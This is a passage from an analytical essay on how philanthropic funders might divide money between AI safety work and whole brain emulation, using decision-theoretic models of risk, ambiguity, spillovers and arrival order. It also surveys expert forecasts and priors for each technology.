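A funder who is averse to risk in how the world goes will care most about improving the futures that would otherwise be worst. Suppose that without the funder the world would be worth 2 if AI arrived first and 10 if emulation did, and that the funder values the logarithm of the total. Emulation's share then falls from 1.2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the two values are swapped, it rises to about 20 per cent. This kind of risk aversion therefore supports hedging towards emulation only if the world would be more dangerous with emulation first. Most people who worry about AI believe it would be more dangerous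 with AI first, so for them risk aversion is a reason to concentrate on AI.

*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that risk avoidance can be a good reason to divide donations among charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one. If the success of two charities is unrelated to the rest of the world's fortunes, giving to both does slightly narrow the range of possible futures. But a donor with $1,000 narrows it so little that they should give all of it to the charity with the higher expected value, even if the difference is small.

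Donors who split their gifts for safety more often worry that they themselves will achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives to both, the chance that his money does no good falls to perhaps 25 per cent. They call his attitude difference-making risk aversion and argue that it conflicts with wanting the world to be better.

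Their first argument uses a coin toss. Without the donor, the world will be worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 in either case, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. B offers the world the same even gamble with one prize slightly improved. A donor who is averse to risk in her own contribution nevertheless picks A, because A guarantees that she adds something. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of what she adds, she sticks with A until B's bonus reaches 20. (A footnote in the paper puts the limit at 2.5, which does not follow from its own figures.)

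The other argument concerns two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky option, they save four lives for certain. If both are cautious about their own contributions and choose the safe option, they also save four lives but do the harm twice.

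Funders choosing between technologies are in much the same position as Rio and Renzo, because only one path can arrive first. Suppose there are two equal funders and two equally likely paths, with returns that do not diminish, and each funder must spend a tenth of its budget to enter a path. If each funder specialises in a different path, the one that arrives first will have received 0.9 of a budget after entry costs. Each funder would feel safer splitting its money between the paths, but both would then pay both entry costs, and the path that arrives first would have received only 0.8 of a budget, which does not make the world any safer.

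Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being cautious about what they achieve together. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this position is stable, since there is no obvious reason to consider only what two people achieve together rather than what everybody does. A donor who considers everybody again cares about how the world goes.

Difference-making risk aversion also has consequences that few of its adherents would want. *On the desire to make a difference* describes another donor, Evie, whose gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing human extinction. If she wants to be sure of making a difference, she should fund bed nets instead of work on long-run risks. The same reasoning would lead a cautious funder to abandon both AI and emulation rather than divide its money between them. *Better difference-making views* adds that the attitude may favour doing nothing, because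 almost any intervention can backfire and a cautious donor gives extra weight to the harm she might cause. This objection applies especially to promotional grants, which can bring a dangerous technology closer.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may care about the difference they themselves make because they want a meaningful life. They do not claim that caring about this is immoral. A private donor is entitled to want a meaningful life, but that wish is a poor basis for a funder's strategy.

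### Unknown probabilities

Some people are comfortable with risk but dislike not knowing the odds. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour they need, although they have no reason to think the second holds fewer balls of that colour. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it seems a natural response to questions about emulation, where there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the odds.

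Suppose a funder will say only that emulation has a 2 to 18 per cent chance of arriving first. If it maximises expected value and treats both ends of the range alike, it uses the midpoint of 10 per cent and gives emulation 1.2 per cent of the budget. If it is as ambiguity-averse as possible, it judges every division by the least favourable probability in the range, which is 18 per cent, and gives emulation 4.6 per cent. If the true probability is 10 per cent, this larger share lowers expected value by only about half of 1 per cent. If the range extended to 50 per cent, the ambiguity-averse funder would split its budget evenly.

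The coin toss argument doesn't apply to ambiguity aversion. Greaves and colleagues point out that a donor can dislike unknown odds in her own contribution and still always prefer an option that is plainly a better gamble for the world. But the problem of Rio and Renzo still applies to her. In the version with urns, one donor needs a black ball and the other a red one. A win from the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win from the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both bet on the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win, so together they face no ambiguity. If each avoids it, they save 10 lives, which is slightly less good than they could have done.

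Aversion to ambiguity about how the world goes may also favor concentrating effort rather than splitting it. Greaves and colleagues imagine Catalina, who can build ties with either of two parties before an unpredictable election and later use those ties to improve the winner's policies. If she wants her own influence to be predictable, she should befriend both parties, but if she wants the country's future to be predictable, she should befriend only the party that would govern worse. By analogy, a funder that cannot say how likely emulation is, but is sure that an AI transition would go worse than an emulation one without help, reduces ambiguity about how the world goes by funding work on AI.

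### Division among worldviews

The best-known case for dividing a large philanthropic budget is about values as much as probabilities. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind several *worldviews*, meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview combines beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty.

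Karnofsky began with the case against splitting money between causes. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that its top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. By Karnofsky's rough figures, campaigns against cages gave hens the equivalent of an extra year of life for about a cent. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and someone who thinks chickens do not matter should think them worthless. It would be a strange coincidence if the right value for a hen's life fell in the narrow range where both deserve money.

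Karnofsky's main answer was diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others. Let X be the good done by spending a tenth of the budget on an ordinary worldview. Putting everything into the best one achieves 10X, and an even split achieves 14X. If his guess holds at every level of funding, η is about 0.7, and the best plan gives the leading worldview a little over half the money and achieves nearly 16X. This is not hedging in the strict sense, because spreading the money raises expected value. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

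Two of his other reasons apply even if the leading worldview is much better than the others. One is that a funder with staff in many fields can expand quickly in whichever turns out to matter, and even a risk-neutral funder should pay for that flexibility. The other is that people with different values, negotiating before any of them knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should support the others' causes until returns fall off. The rich party would lose perhaps half of what it could otherwise achieve, while the others would gain far more by their own standards.

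The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, relies more on moral philosophy than earlier versions did. It names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. It holds that they may share no common scale, so the funder generally allocates money by how credible it finds each one. Coefficient Giving admits that this position is controversial and that acting on it means failing to maximise impact by any single standard.

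That argument is of little help to a funder choosing between AI and emulation. Which of them arrives first is a question of fact, and two funders who disagree about it can still agree on how much each outcome would matter. Moral disagreement is mainly about the status of the ems themselves. Someone who thinks an emulated person's suffering counts like anyone else's will consider the stakes enormous in a world with billions of ems, while someone who thinks software cannot suffer will consider them much smaller. If no common scale exists for those two views, a funder might set aside some money for the first. The amount would then depend on how credible that view is, and not only on the chance of emulation.

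### The risk-neutral reply

Investors diversify because losing everything would be a disaster for them. Karnofsky saw no equivalent in philanthropy, where a funder whose project fails has simply done no good with that money. Coefficient Giving still makes this point and concludes that philanthropists can take larger risks than investors.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that it is a mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). People imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, so they avoid long projects. But a five-year project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative is still the better choice, even if that danger halves its expected value.

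In Ord's example, regret pushes everyone towards quick projects rather than spreading them out, because they picture the regret of being overtaken most vividly. Minimax regret would at least require them to weigh the opposite regret, of having prepared only for a date that passed without transformative AI. Ord thinks the date of transformative AI is very uncertain, and wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period while individuals specialise.

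The same division of labour works across technologies. If a hundred equal donors together want emulation to receive about 1 per cent of their money, one of them can give it everything and the rest can give it nothing. That donor will probably achieve nothing, since emulation has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving first. But the world faces the same risks as it would if all hundred had given emulation 1 per cent of their gifts, and one larger grant is more likely to fund a working team than a hundred small ones. Coefficient Giving likewise thinks that smaller donors, or those with firm convictions, can sensibly keep to one area. It spreads its own grants because of its size. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

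### Risk attitudes in an allocation model

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has tried to quantify these attitudes. It does not compare AI with emulation, but its methods would apply to that comparison too. It has said it will evaluate options by expected value and by other decision theories, such as risk-weighted expected utility, and look for options that do well under all of them. Risk-weighted expected utility gives less weight to the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If a funder squares that probability, a 90 per cent chance counts as 81 per cent, and emulation's share in the example above rises from 1.2 to 5.2 per cent. This is close to the share that the most ambiguity-averse funder would give it.

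Different kinds of risk aversion can favor different choices. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* compares helping chickens and people with helping insects, which are very numerous but relatively unlikely to be sentient. One kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects, and two others weaken it.

Rethink Priorities (2026) built risk attitudes into the Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in May to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. According to its *Methodology*, the fund's model starts with thousands to millions of simulations of what each recipient fund achieves. Each worldview has its own moral weights and attitude to risk, which the model uses to turn the simulations into one score per fund. The model then divides the whole budget using each of six procedures for reaching a compromise among the worldviews, and takes a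 weighted average of the six divisions. It allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's marginal value each time that fund receives money.

One of the risk profiles discounts the best 2.5 per cent of outcomes and counts the rest in full. Rethink Priorities calls the threshold a judgement call and says a different one would have changed the results. The threshold would matter a great deal for unlikely technologies. If a grant pays off only in a scenario with a 2 per cent chance, all of its benefit is discounted, whereas if the chance is 10 per cent, three quarters of the favourable outcomes count in full. So a funder that adopts this kind of caution will put less into the least likely paths than a risk-neutral funder would, which is the opposite of hedging.

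Nenadov Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the fund's first payments totalled more than $700,000, divided according to the model's recommended split. That is well under half of one $2 million step. A donor with $700,000 who cared only about expected value, and took other funders' grants as given, would normally give it all to whichever fund was best at the margin. The split makes sense if the money is the first instalment of a much larger sum, or if the donors want to share in a portfolio for its own sake.

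### Work that is useful in several scenarios

A funder can also avoid choosing between paths by paying for work that would help whichever one arrives first. Suppose a unit of this general work does as much good in each scenario as k units of specialised work. At the best division between AI and emulation, the last unit of specialised work has the same expected value on both paths. A unit of general work helps on both paths, so it is worth 2k times as much, and it is the better choice if k is above one half. With ten paths, k would only have to exceed one tenth.

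With k at 0.8, the funder in the 90 and 10 per cent example should spend about 24 per cent of its budget on general work, the rest on AI, and nothing specifically on emulation. This raises its expected value from 0.906 to 0.922. If emulation arrives first, the funder achieves 0.43 instead of 0.11, which is more protection than a 10 per cent hedge would provide. With k below one half, this funder should spend nothing on general work.

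The decision then depends on k, which nobody has measured. A funder can estimate it by asking specialists on each path how much of their own work they would give up to have the general work done. If an AI researcher would trade at most a month of her own project for a year of work on institutions, her answer implies a k of about one twelfth.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests several candidates. It argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power may become fixed this century for a very long time, perhaps along with the treatment and legal rights of digital beings. Its proposals include clauses that force governments to reauthorise major treaties, and institutions that keep any one country or company from dominating AGI. Limits on concentrated power would probably matter in a world of ems too, since whoever owned the computers could run enormous numbers of workers.

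Research on the moral status of digital minds also applies to both paths, but unevenly. An em would share its structure with a human brain, so the evidence that people are conscious would apply to it fairly directly, whereas a designed AI system offers no such comparison. A study of legal personhood might therefore have a high k, while a study of which physical processes produce experience might help much more with one path than the other. Neither study would help much with molecular manufacturing.

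Better forecasting is useful on every path, but only if it changes someone's decision. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, recommends testing plans against several scenarios as well as forecasting which will occur. It notes that strong international regulation could help in many AI scenarios, whereas some other plans work only if making AI safe turns out to be technically easy. The number of combinations to test quickly becomes unmanageable. One study it reviews, of European competition law, had 486 combinations of assumptions and examined the assumptions one at a time instead of testing every combination. Another had more than 15 million combinations. A claim that a policy is good "in every scenario" therefore usually covers only the scenarios its supporters considered.

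General work can also do harm across many scenarios. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hypothetical example of a strong world government that would cut the chance of extinction by engineered pathogens from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future 5 per cent less valuable through authoritarian control and lost diversity. If a good future is worth 100, the world government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, because it prevents extinction in one scenario in a hundred and makes the future worse in all the others.

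A project that would be useful whichever technology comes first can still fail. If an institution has an even chance of collapsing, a collapse would remove its benefits in every scenario. General work protects a funder against being wrong about which technology comes first, but the funder still has to support several projects to protect against some of them failing.

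## Funding that changes which technology arrives first

The 1/η rule treats each path's chance of arriving first as fixed. A promotional grant changes those chances, so a funder cannot use the rule to decide whether to make the grant or how large it should be.

Let p be the chance that emulation arrives before AI, Vₑ how well the world goes if emulation comes first, and Vₐ how well it goes if AI does. A grant that raises p by a small amount Δp changes the expected value of the future by

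Δp × (Vₑ − Vₐ).

If the world would do better with AI first, the grant does harm, whereas in Sandberg's model effort on the wrong scenario has no effect.

Vₑ and Vₐ measure the whole outcome, not just the funder's contribution to it. If they measured only that contribution, a funder that had spent heavily on preparing for emulation would appear to gain by making emulation more likely to arrive first, even if an emulation-first world went terribly.

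Doubling the speed of both AI and emulation leaves p where it was and gives everyone half as long to prepare.

### Steering the order of arrival

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of *differential technological development*, which he developed further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. Bostrom also conjectured that as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, a funder might be unable to prevent a technology but still able to affect what arrives before it. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is far more useful the year before the virus appears than the year after.

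The principle can also apply within AI. The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project describes a future in which developers concentrate on powerful tools with little ability to act on their own, hoping to get most of the benefits of AGI that way. A companion scenario puts defensive and decentralised technologies first. Both scenarios illustrate what such steering might look like, without estimating how likely it is to work.

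Emulation is a harder case because it isn't obvious whether to count it as a dangerous technology or as a defence against one.

### Would emulation first be safer?

According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons to think emulation would be safer than AI, and has doubts about all of them. The first is that emulations would be easier to understand, because people have long experience of how human minds behave. But people know much less about how a modified mind would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understood. The second is that emulations would inherit human values. But copying those values may take a more accurate emulation than copying the ability to do a job, and humans are often not very nice. The third is that emulation might bring a slower transition, because emulated people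 would be faster and more numerous than other people but not vastly more intelligent. A slower transition would leave more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make it more likely that many competing powers emerge, which Bostrom regards as a danger.

Recent work on the technical requirements for emulation reinforces the doubt about values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* identifies the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with altered learning, personality and emotional control, but it could still be good enough to employ.

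Even if each emulation began as a perfect copy of a human mind, the population of emulations might not stay familiar. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes an employer who saves an emulated worker's state when it is most productive, starts a fresh copy for each short task and deletes it afterwards. Emulations that accept deletion would be much cheaper to employ than those that resist it. Competition would therefore favour what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies and so might attack.

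The same trait could make the world easier to govern. Rival states could inspect one another using joint teams of copies whose loyalties each side had tested, and reset the teams to their saved states before their views drifted. Such teams could enforce a ban on dangerous research, but they could also enforce a permanent dictatorship. Shulman advises selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, which is protective work that doesn't require developing emulation sooner.

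The argument about time favours promotion more. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines a project with a four-year lead over its nearest rival, about the lead she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If the project reaches emulation first and runs its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they have four thousand years to work out how to build AI safely. The 2026 memo estimates that emulations will run at no more than about five times human speed, which would give the researchers at most about twenty years. It also estimates that each emulation will cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or roughly $175 million to $700 million for a year of continuous running. Computers may improve a great deal before anyone builds an emulation, but on these figures the first ones would add only a small research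 staff.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, want emulation sooner for nearly the opposite reason. Early emulations would run on slower processors, so their effects would spread more gradually, giving people outside the computers the time they need to adjust. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of rapid change by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Emulated researchers would need fast processors to gain extra time to think, so an advocate of emulation cannot claim both benefits in full.

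Eckersley and Sandberg add that the risks of emulation depend on computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if computer owners can keep control of their processors, and in that case they recommend developing it in the open. If thieves can easily take over processing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, and openness may make matters worse.

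### One transition or two

Emulation would probably not end the danger from AI. As Salamon points out, if human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster. A world that reaches emulation first therefore has to survive two transitions, when it might have faced only one by going straight to AI.

If emulation came first, the later transition to AI might be milder. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived, so AI would have less of an advantage over them, and Bostrom thinks control is probably easier when the difference in ability is smaller. The group that led in emulation might also be able to develop AI with little interference from rivals. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure whether it lowers the total risk of both.

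Whether an emulation transition followed by an AI transition is better than going straight to AI depends on how dangerous the direct route would be. The table is for a 90 per cent chance that the emulation transition goes well. It shows how likely the later AI transition must then be to go well for the two routes to be equally safe.

| Chance that going straight to AI turns out well | Success rate needed for AI after emulation |
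|---|---|
| 14% | 16% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 100% |

Someone who already expects AI to go well has almost nothing to gain from a detour that carries its own 10 per cent risk, but for a pessimist, a slight improvement in AI's prospects is enough to justify it. Bostrom likewise thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humanity will solve the problem of controlling AI, if they are also not very worried about a second transition or competing powers and expect emulation and AI to arrive at similar times.

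The 14 per cent in the first row is a rough estimate of the chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first. It comes from participants in a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on machine superintelligence. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the workshop's report, parts of which are quoted in the discussion thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Despite the 14 per cent estimate, the participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. They treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and an earlier arrival seemed to lower the chance of success. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledge many shortcomings in how these opinions were gathered.

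Two years earlier, the vast majority of participants in a workshop at the 2009 summit had said in an informal poll that emulation would be a safer route to AGI, as Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*. The two results are compatible, because emulation could be the safer technology to have first and still be a bad one to promote if funding did little to change the order and mainly sped everything up.

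### A race with constant chances

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and emulation has a 1 per cent chance. These rates are invented. If the chances are spread evenly through each year, emulation has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9 per cent, chance of arriving first, and the average wait for the first arrival is 100 ÷ 11, or 9.1 years. The last column of the table replaces emulation's constant chance with four technical stages.

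| Change | Emulation first, constant chance | Average wait for first arrival, constant chance | Emulation first, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9.1 years | 0.7% |
| Double emulation's rate | 17% | 8.3 years | 3.9% |
| Halve AI's rate | 17% | 16.7 years | 3.9% |
| Double both | 9% | 4.5 years | 0.7% |

Doubling emulation's rate has the same effect on the order of arrival as halving AI's, because the order depends only on the ratio between the rates. But doubling emulation's rate shortens the world's time to prepare by about nine months on average, while halving AI's lengthens it by more than seven years. Halving AI's rate may be much harder, though, since AI is a large industry and emulation is a small field in which a single donor might make a visible difference.

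Assuming a constant yearly chance overstates how likely emulation is to arrive first, because it gives emulation the same 1 per cent chance this year as in 2060, even though nobody could build one this year. Saad (2025) considers it possible that detailed human emulations will remain out of reach for decades. Researchers would first have to model how neurons behave, then emulate a small animal, then a mouse, then a person. If each of these four stages takes 25 years on average, the expected total is still the 100 years that a 1 per cent yearly chance implies. But emulation now arrives first only if every stage is finished before AI arrives. Each stage has a 4 ÷ 14 chance of being finished before AI arrives, so the chance of finishing all four in time is (4 ÷ 14)⁴, or 0.7 per cent.

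Doubling the pace of all four stages makes whole brain emulation almost six times as likely to arrive first, but this adds only about 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 8 under a constant chance of arrival. Doubling the pace of a single stage raises the likelihood from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. A grant for better brain scanners, for example, does little to change which technology arrives first unless somebody else pays to speed up the other stages.

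### Spillovers to AI

In the race as described so far, funding emulation does not change how fast AI progresses. Salamon doubted that this was realistic. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also help people build *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that spillover into AI is nearly unavoidable. Researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they can emulate a whole one, and AI developers are best placed to use those parts. Solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would therefore do harm, and a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model makes this worse, because training is much more likely to find a method that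 works than the one humans use. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift into something else. The essay also argues that secrecy would not help much, because such a large project could not plausibly reach a full emulation without leaks.

There is little historical evidence for this. The essay acknowledges that AI seems to have gained little from neuroscience so far, which it attributes to neuroscience's limited progress. It cites Flourish as an example of present danger, a company with $500 million in funding where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Public funders are also interested. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* describes a two-day workshop on the convergence of the two fields that drew nearly 2,000 people. A funder cannot assume that AI developers will overlook useful results, but because so many people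 are already looking, its own grant may add less to what they find.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* summarises a discussion in which Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, and Anders Sandberg were less worried. They thought emulation research might not help AI very much, which could be the case if researchers can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. One participant in the 2012 thread similarly argued that knowing how a neuron works may bring an engineer little closer to intelligence than knowing how a transistor works. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them.

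Koene and Sandberg's position is more convincing for scanning than for the rest of the work. Researchers can copy a brain's wiring without understanding it, but to run the copy they also need the rules by which neurons learn, which are what AI developers would most like to have. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence than their other conclusions, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also allows that mapping the brain's connections might be an exception. But Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so the work with the least spillover into AI may do little to bring emulation closer.

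If emulation arrives all at once rather than bit by bit, developers get fewer partial results to borrow, but the world has less warning. *Superintelligence 27* cites the possibility of abrupt progress as a reason to doubt that emulation would bring a slower transition than AI.

In the race with constant chances, suppose a programme that doubles emulation's rate also raises AI's from 10 to 11 per cent a year. Emulation's chance of being first is then 15 per cent, instead of the 17 per cent it would have been without this spillover, so it keeps most of its gain. But the average wait for the first arrival falls to 7.7 years, almost a year and a half less than with no programme. Moderate spillovers hardly affect the order of arrival, but they reduce the time before the first technology arrives, a concern also raised at the 2011 workshop.

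### Raising human intelligence instead

Cognitive enhancement might help people make better decisions about AI, and it does not require building a new kind of mind. Enhancement could also come after emulation, and Bostrom notes that emulations smarter than today's humans would bring some of the same benefits to a later AI transition.

One participant in the 2012 thread, who thought that safe AI was much harder to build than unsafe AI, had mostly stopped working on the theory of rational decision because it seemed to help both. On this view, work that might bring unsafe AI sooner should wait until emulation or enhanced intelligence had improved the odds. The reply was that if emulation gives safety researchers a thousand years of thinking time, it gives the same to everyone else who can afford the computers. The objection also applies to enhancement, and to answer it a funder needs some reason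 to expect the additional talent to favour safety. One plausible reason is that intelligence may improve foresight more than it improves trial and error, though how much more is a guess. Developers can often improve an AI system by trial and error, but they have to foresee a fatal mistake in controlling one.

A more definite obstacle is that embryo methods take twenty-five years to produce any researchers. If AI has a 10 per cent yearly chance of arriving, there is only an 8 per cent chance that it will not have arrived by then. With a 5 per cent yearly chance, that rises to 29 per cent. Halving AI's rate therefore makes embryo selection about three and a half times as likely to be useful before AI arrives, and the multiple would be larger for a method that is not ready yet.

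Brain-computer interfaces avoid the delay because adults could use them. This is one reason people who expect AI soon have grouped them with emulation, treating both as a complement to AI safety research and not only a rival to AI. After its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) in Oxford, the Foresight Institute broadened the subject in its *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), which had a section on low-fidelity emulation and a talk on brain mapping and AI safety. At the end of the institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, participants present projects that can apply for the institute's grants. A low-fidelity emulation would be much easier to build than a full one, but critics fear that AI developers will borrow this sort of partial result.

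### What would make promotion worthwhile

As a rough test, suppose a programme doubles the pace of all four stages, but its spillover raises AI's yearly chance of arriving from 10 to 11 per cent. Emulation's chance of being first rises from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent. If things go well 14 per cent of the time with AI first and 30 per cent with emulation first, counting both transitions, the change in order adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a good future. But the average wait for AI falls from 10 years to 9.1. If a year of preparation adds more than about 0.4 points to the chance of a good future, the programme does net harm. Without the spillover, the programme would add about 0.5 points, which a funder would still have to compare with what the same money could achieve if spent directly on AI safety.

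Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want powerful technology soon, because it might save those people from dying of old age. A funder with this priority might not mind the lost time, and could even see the spillover as a benefit.

Promoting emulation makes a much bigger difference if governments stop the development of advanced AI. During a thirty-year halt, emulation would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing all four stages at its original pace and a 22 per cent chance at double the pace. Promotion would add 19 percentage points to emulation's chance of arriving before the halt ended, compared with about 3 points in the race without a halt. Slowing AI and promoting emulation are therefore complements, and a funder who thinks a long halt is unlikely should be much less willing to pay for emulation.

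*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reaches a similar view by a different calculation. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by about three chances in a million, or 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Nearly all of that reduction comes from futures in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the danger. The memo considers both unlikely. The estimate is very simple, and someone who thinks a moratorium is more likely could reasonably arrive at a figure several times higher.

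## Priors and expert forecasts for each path

The examples so far used invented probabilities. Expert estimates for emulation range from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Much of this spread exists because the experts were answering different questions, though they also disagree about emulation.

### Equal weights under ignorance

If a funder knows nothing about the paths and weights them equally, the probability it gives each one depends on how it divides them, as the earlier split of AI at 2040 showed. With AI, emulation and molecular manufacturing on the list, each gets a one-third chance of arriving first. If the funder divides AI into four scenarios, by early or late arrival and by whether one developer or many control it, the list has six entries and AI's chance doubles to two thirds.

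The funder can avoid this by weighting the paths first and then dividing each path's weight among its scenarios. AI then keeps its one-third weight no matter how many scenarios it contains. But the funder still has to decide what counts as a path. A funder who counts emulation as a kind of AI might give half the weight to software minds and half to molecular manufacturing, which would leave AI and emulation with a quarter each.

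Dates raise the same difficulty, because two priors can both be meant to express ignorance of the date and still give very different probabilities. If AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next hundred years, it has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in the first twenty. If the probability is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years, so that AI is as likely to take between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100, that chance is 65 per cent.

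A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace bases the chance of success partly on past failures. If people have tried something n times without success, the chance that the next m tries will also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, counts as one try, AI has a 22 per cent chance of arriving in the next twenty years. Emulation, counted from its 2007 workshop, has a 50 per cent chance, only because the younger field has had less time to fail. Counting effort instead of years may reverse the order. Under the rule, a field with a long record of failure has about an even chance of succeeding before its total effort doubles, which favours whichever field is growing faster.

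A funder can still use equal weights as a test. If its preferred division of the budget changes a lot when it redraws the list of paths, the division depends more on how the list is drawn than on evidence.

### Reference classes and growth modes

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) uses the Human Genome Project as a reference class, or comparable past case, for brain scanning and assumes about a decade from the first serious experiments to success. He finds no such comparison for turning a scan into a working model. Researchers would have to make a good deal of progress before they knew what kind of problem it was, and by then knowing the right reference class would not help them predict how long the work would take.

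Earlier attempts to simulate brains are a less encouraging reference class. An expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) thinks many of them failed to meet their goals, including a branch of Europe's Human Brain Project (2013–2023).

In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He based this on earlier AI booms. People had been excited about AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each time because of demonstrations that seemed astonishing, and he saw little sign that the boom then under way was different. He had earlier calculated a similar answer from AI researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had come.

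Hanson also asked how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 10 per cent over the next twenty years. If it depends on many small steps, the time needed will probably be within 10 per cent or so of 200 years, and the chance that AI arrives in the next twenty is practically zero. Hanson thought small steps more likely, because citations to academic papers are spread over many modest contributions in every field, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

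Hanson's best-known prior comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he describes the growth of the world economy as a series of eras, each with its own doubling time. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of nearly 300 and then by a factor of 60. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each era also lasted for a similar number of doublings, which suggests that the next jump could come this century.

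Two past jumps are very little data, and even if the pattern holds, it does not show which technology will cause the next one. Hanson's book attributes the next jump to emulation, because owners could copy workers as cheaply as software, but Sandberg pointed out in a review that the same economic argument applies to AI. The pattern does count against embryo selection, because workers who take twenty-five years to grow up cannot double output in weeks.

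### Forecasts of emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour are detailed enough. They did not give a probability.

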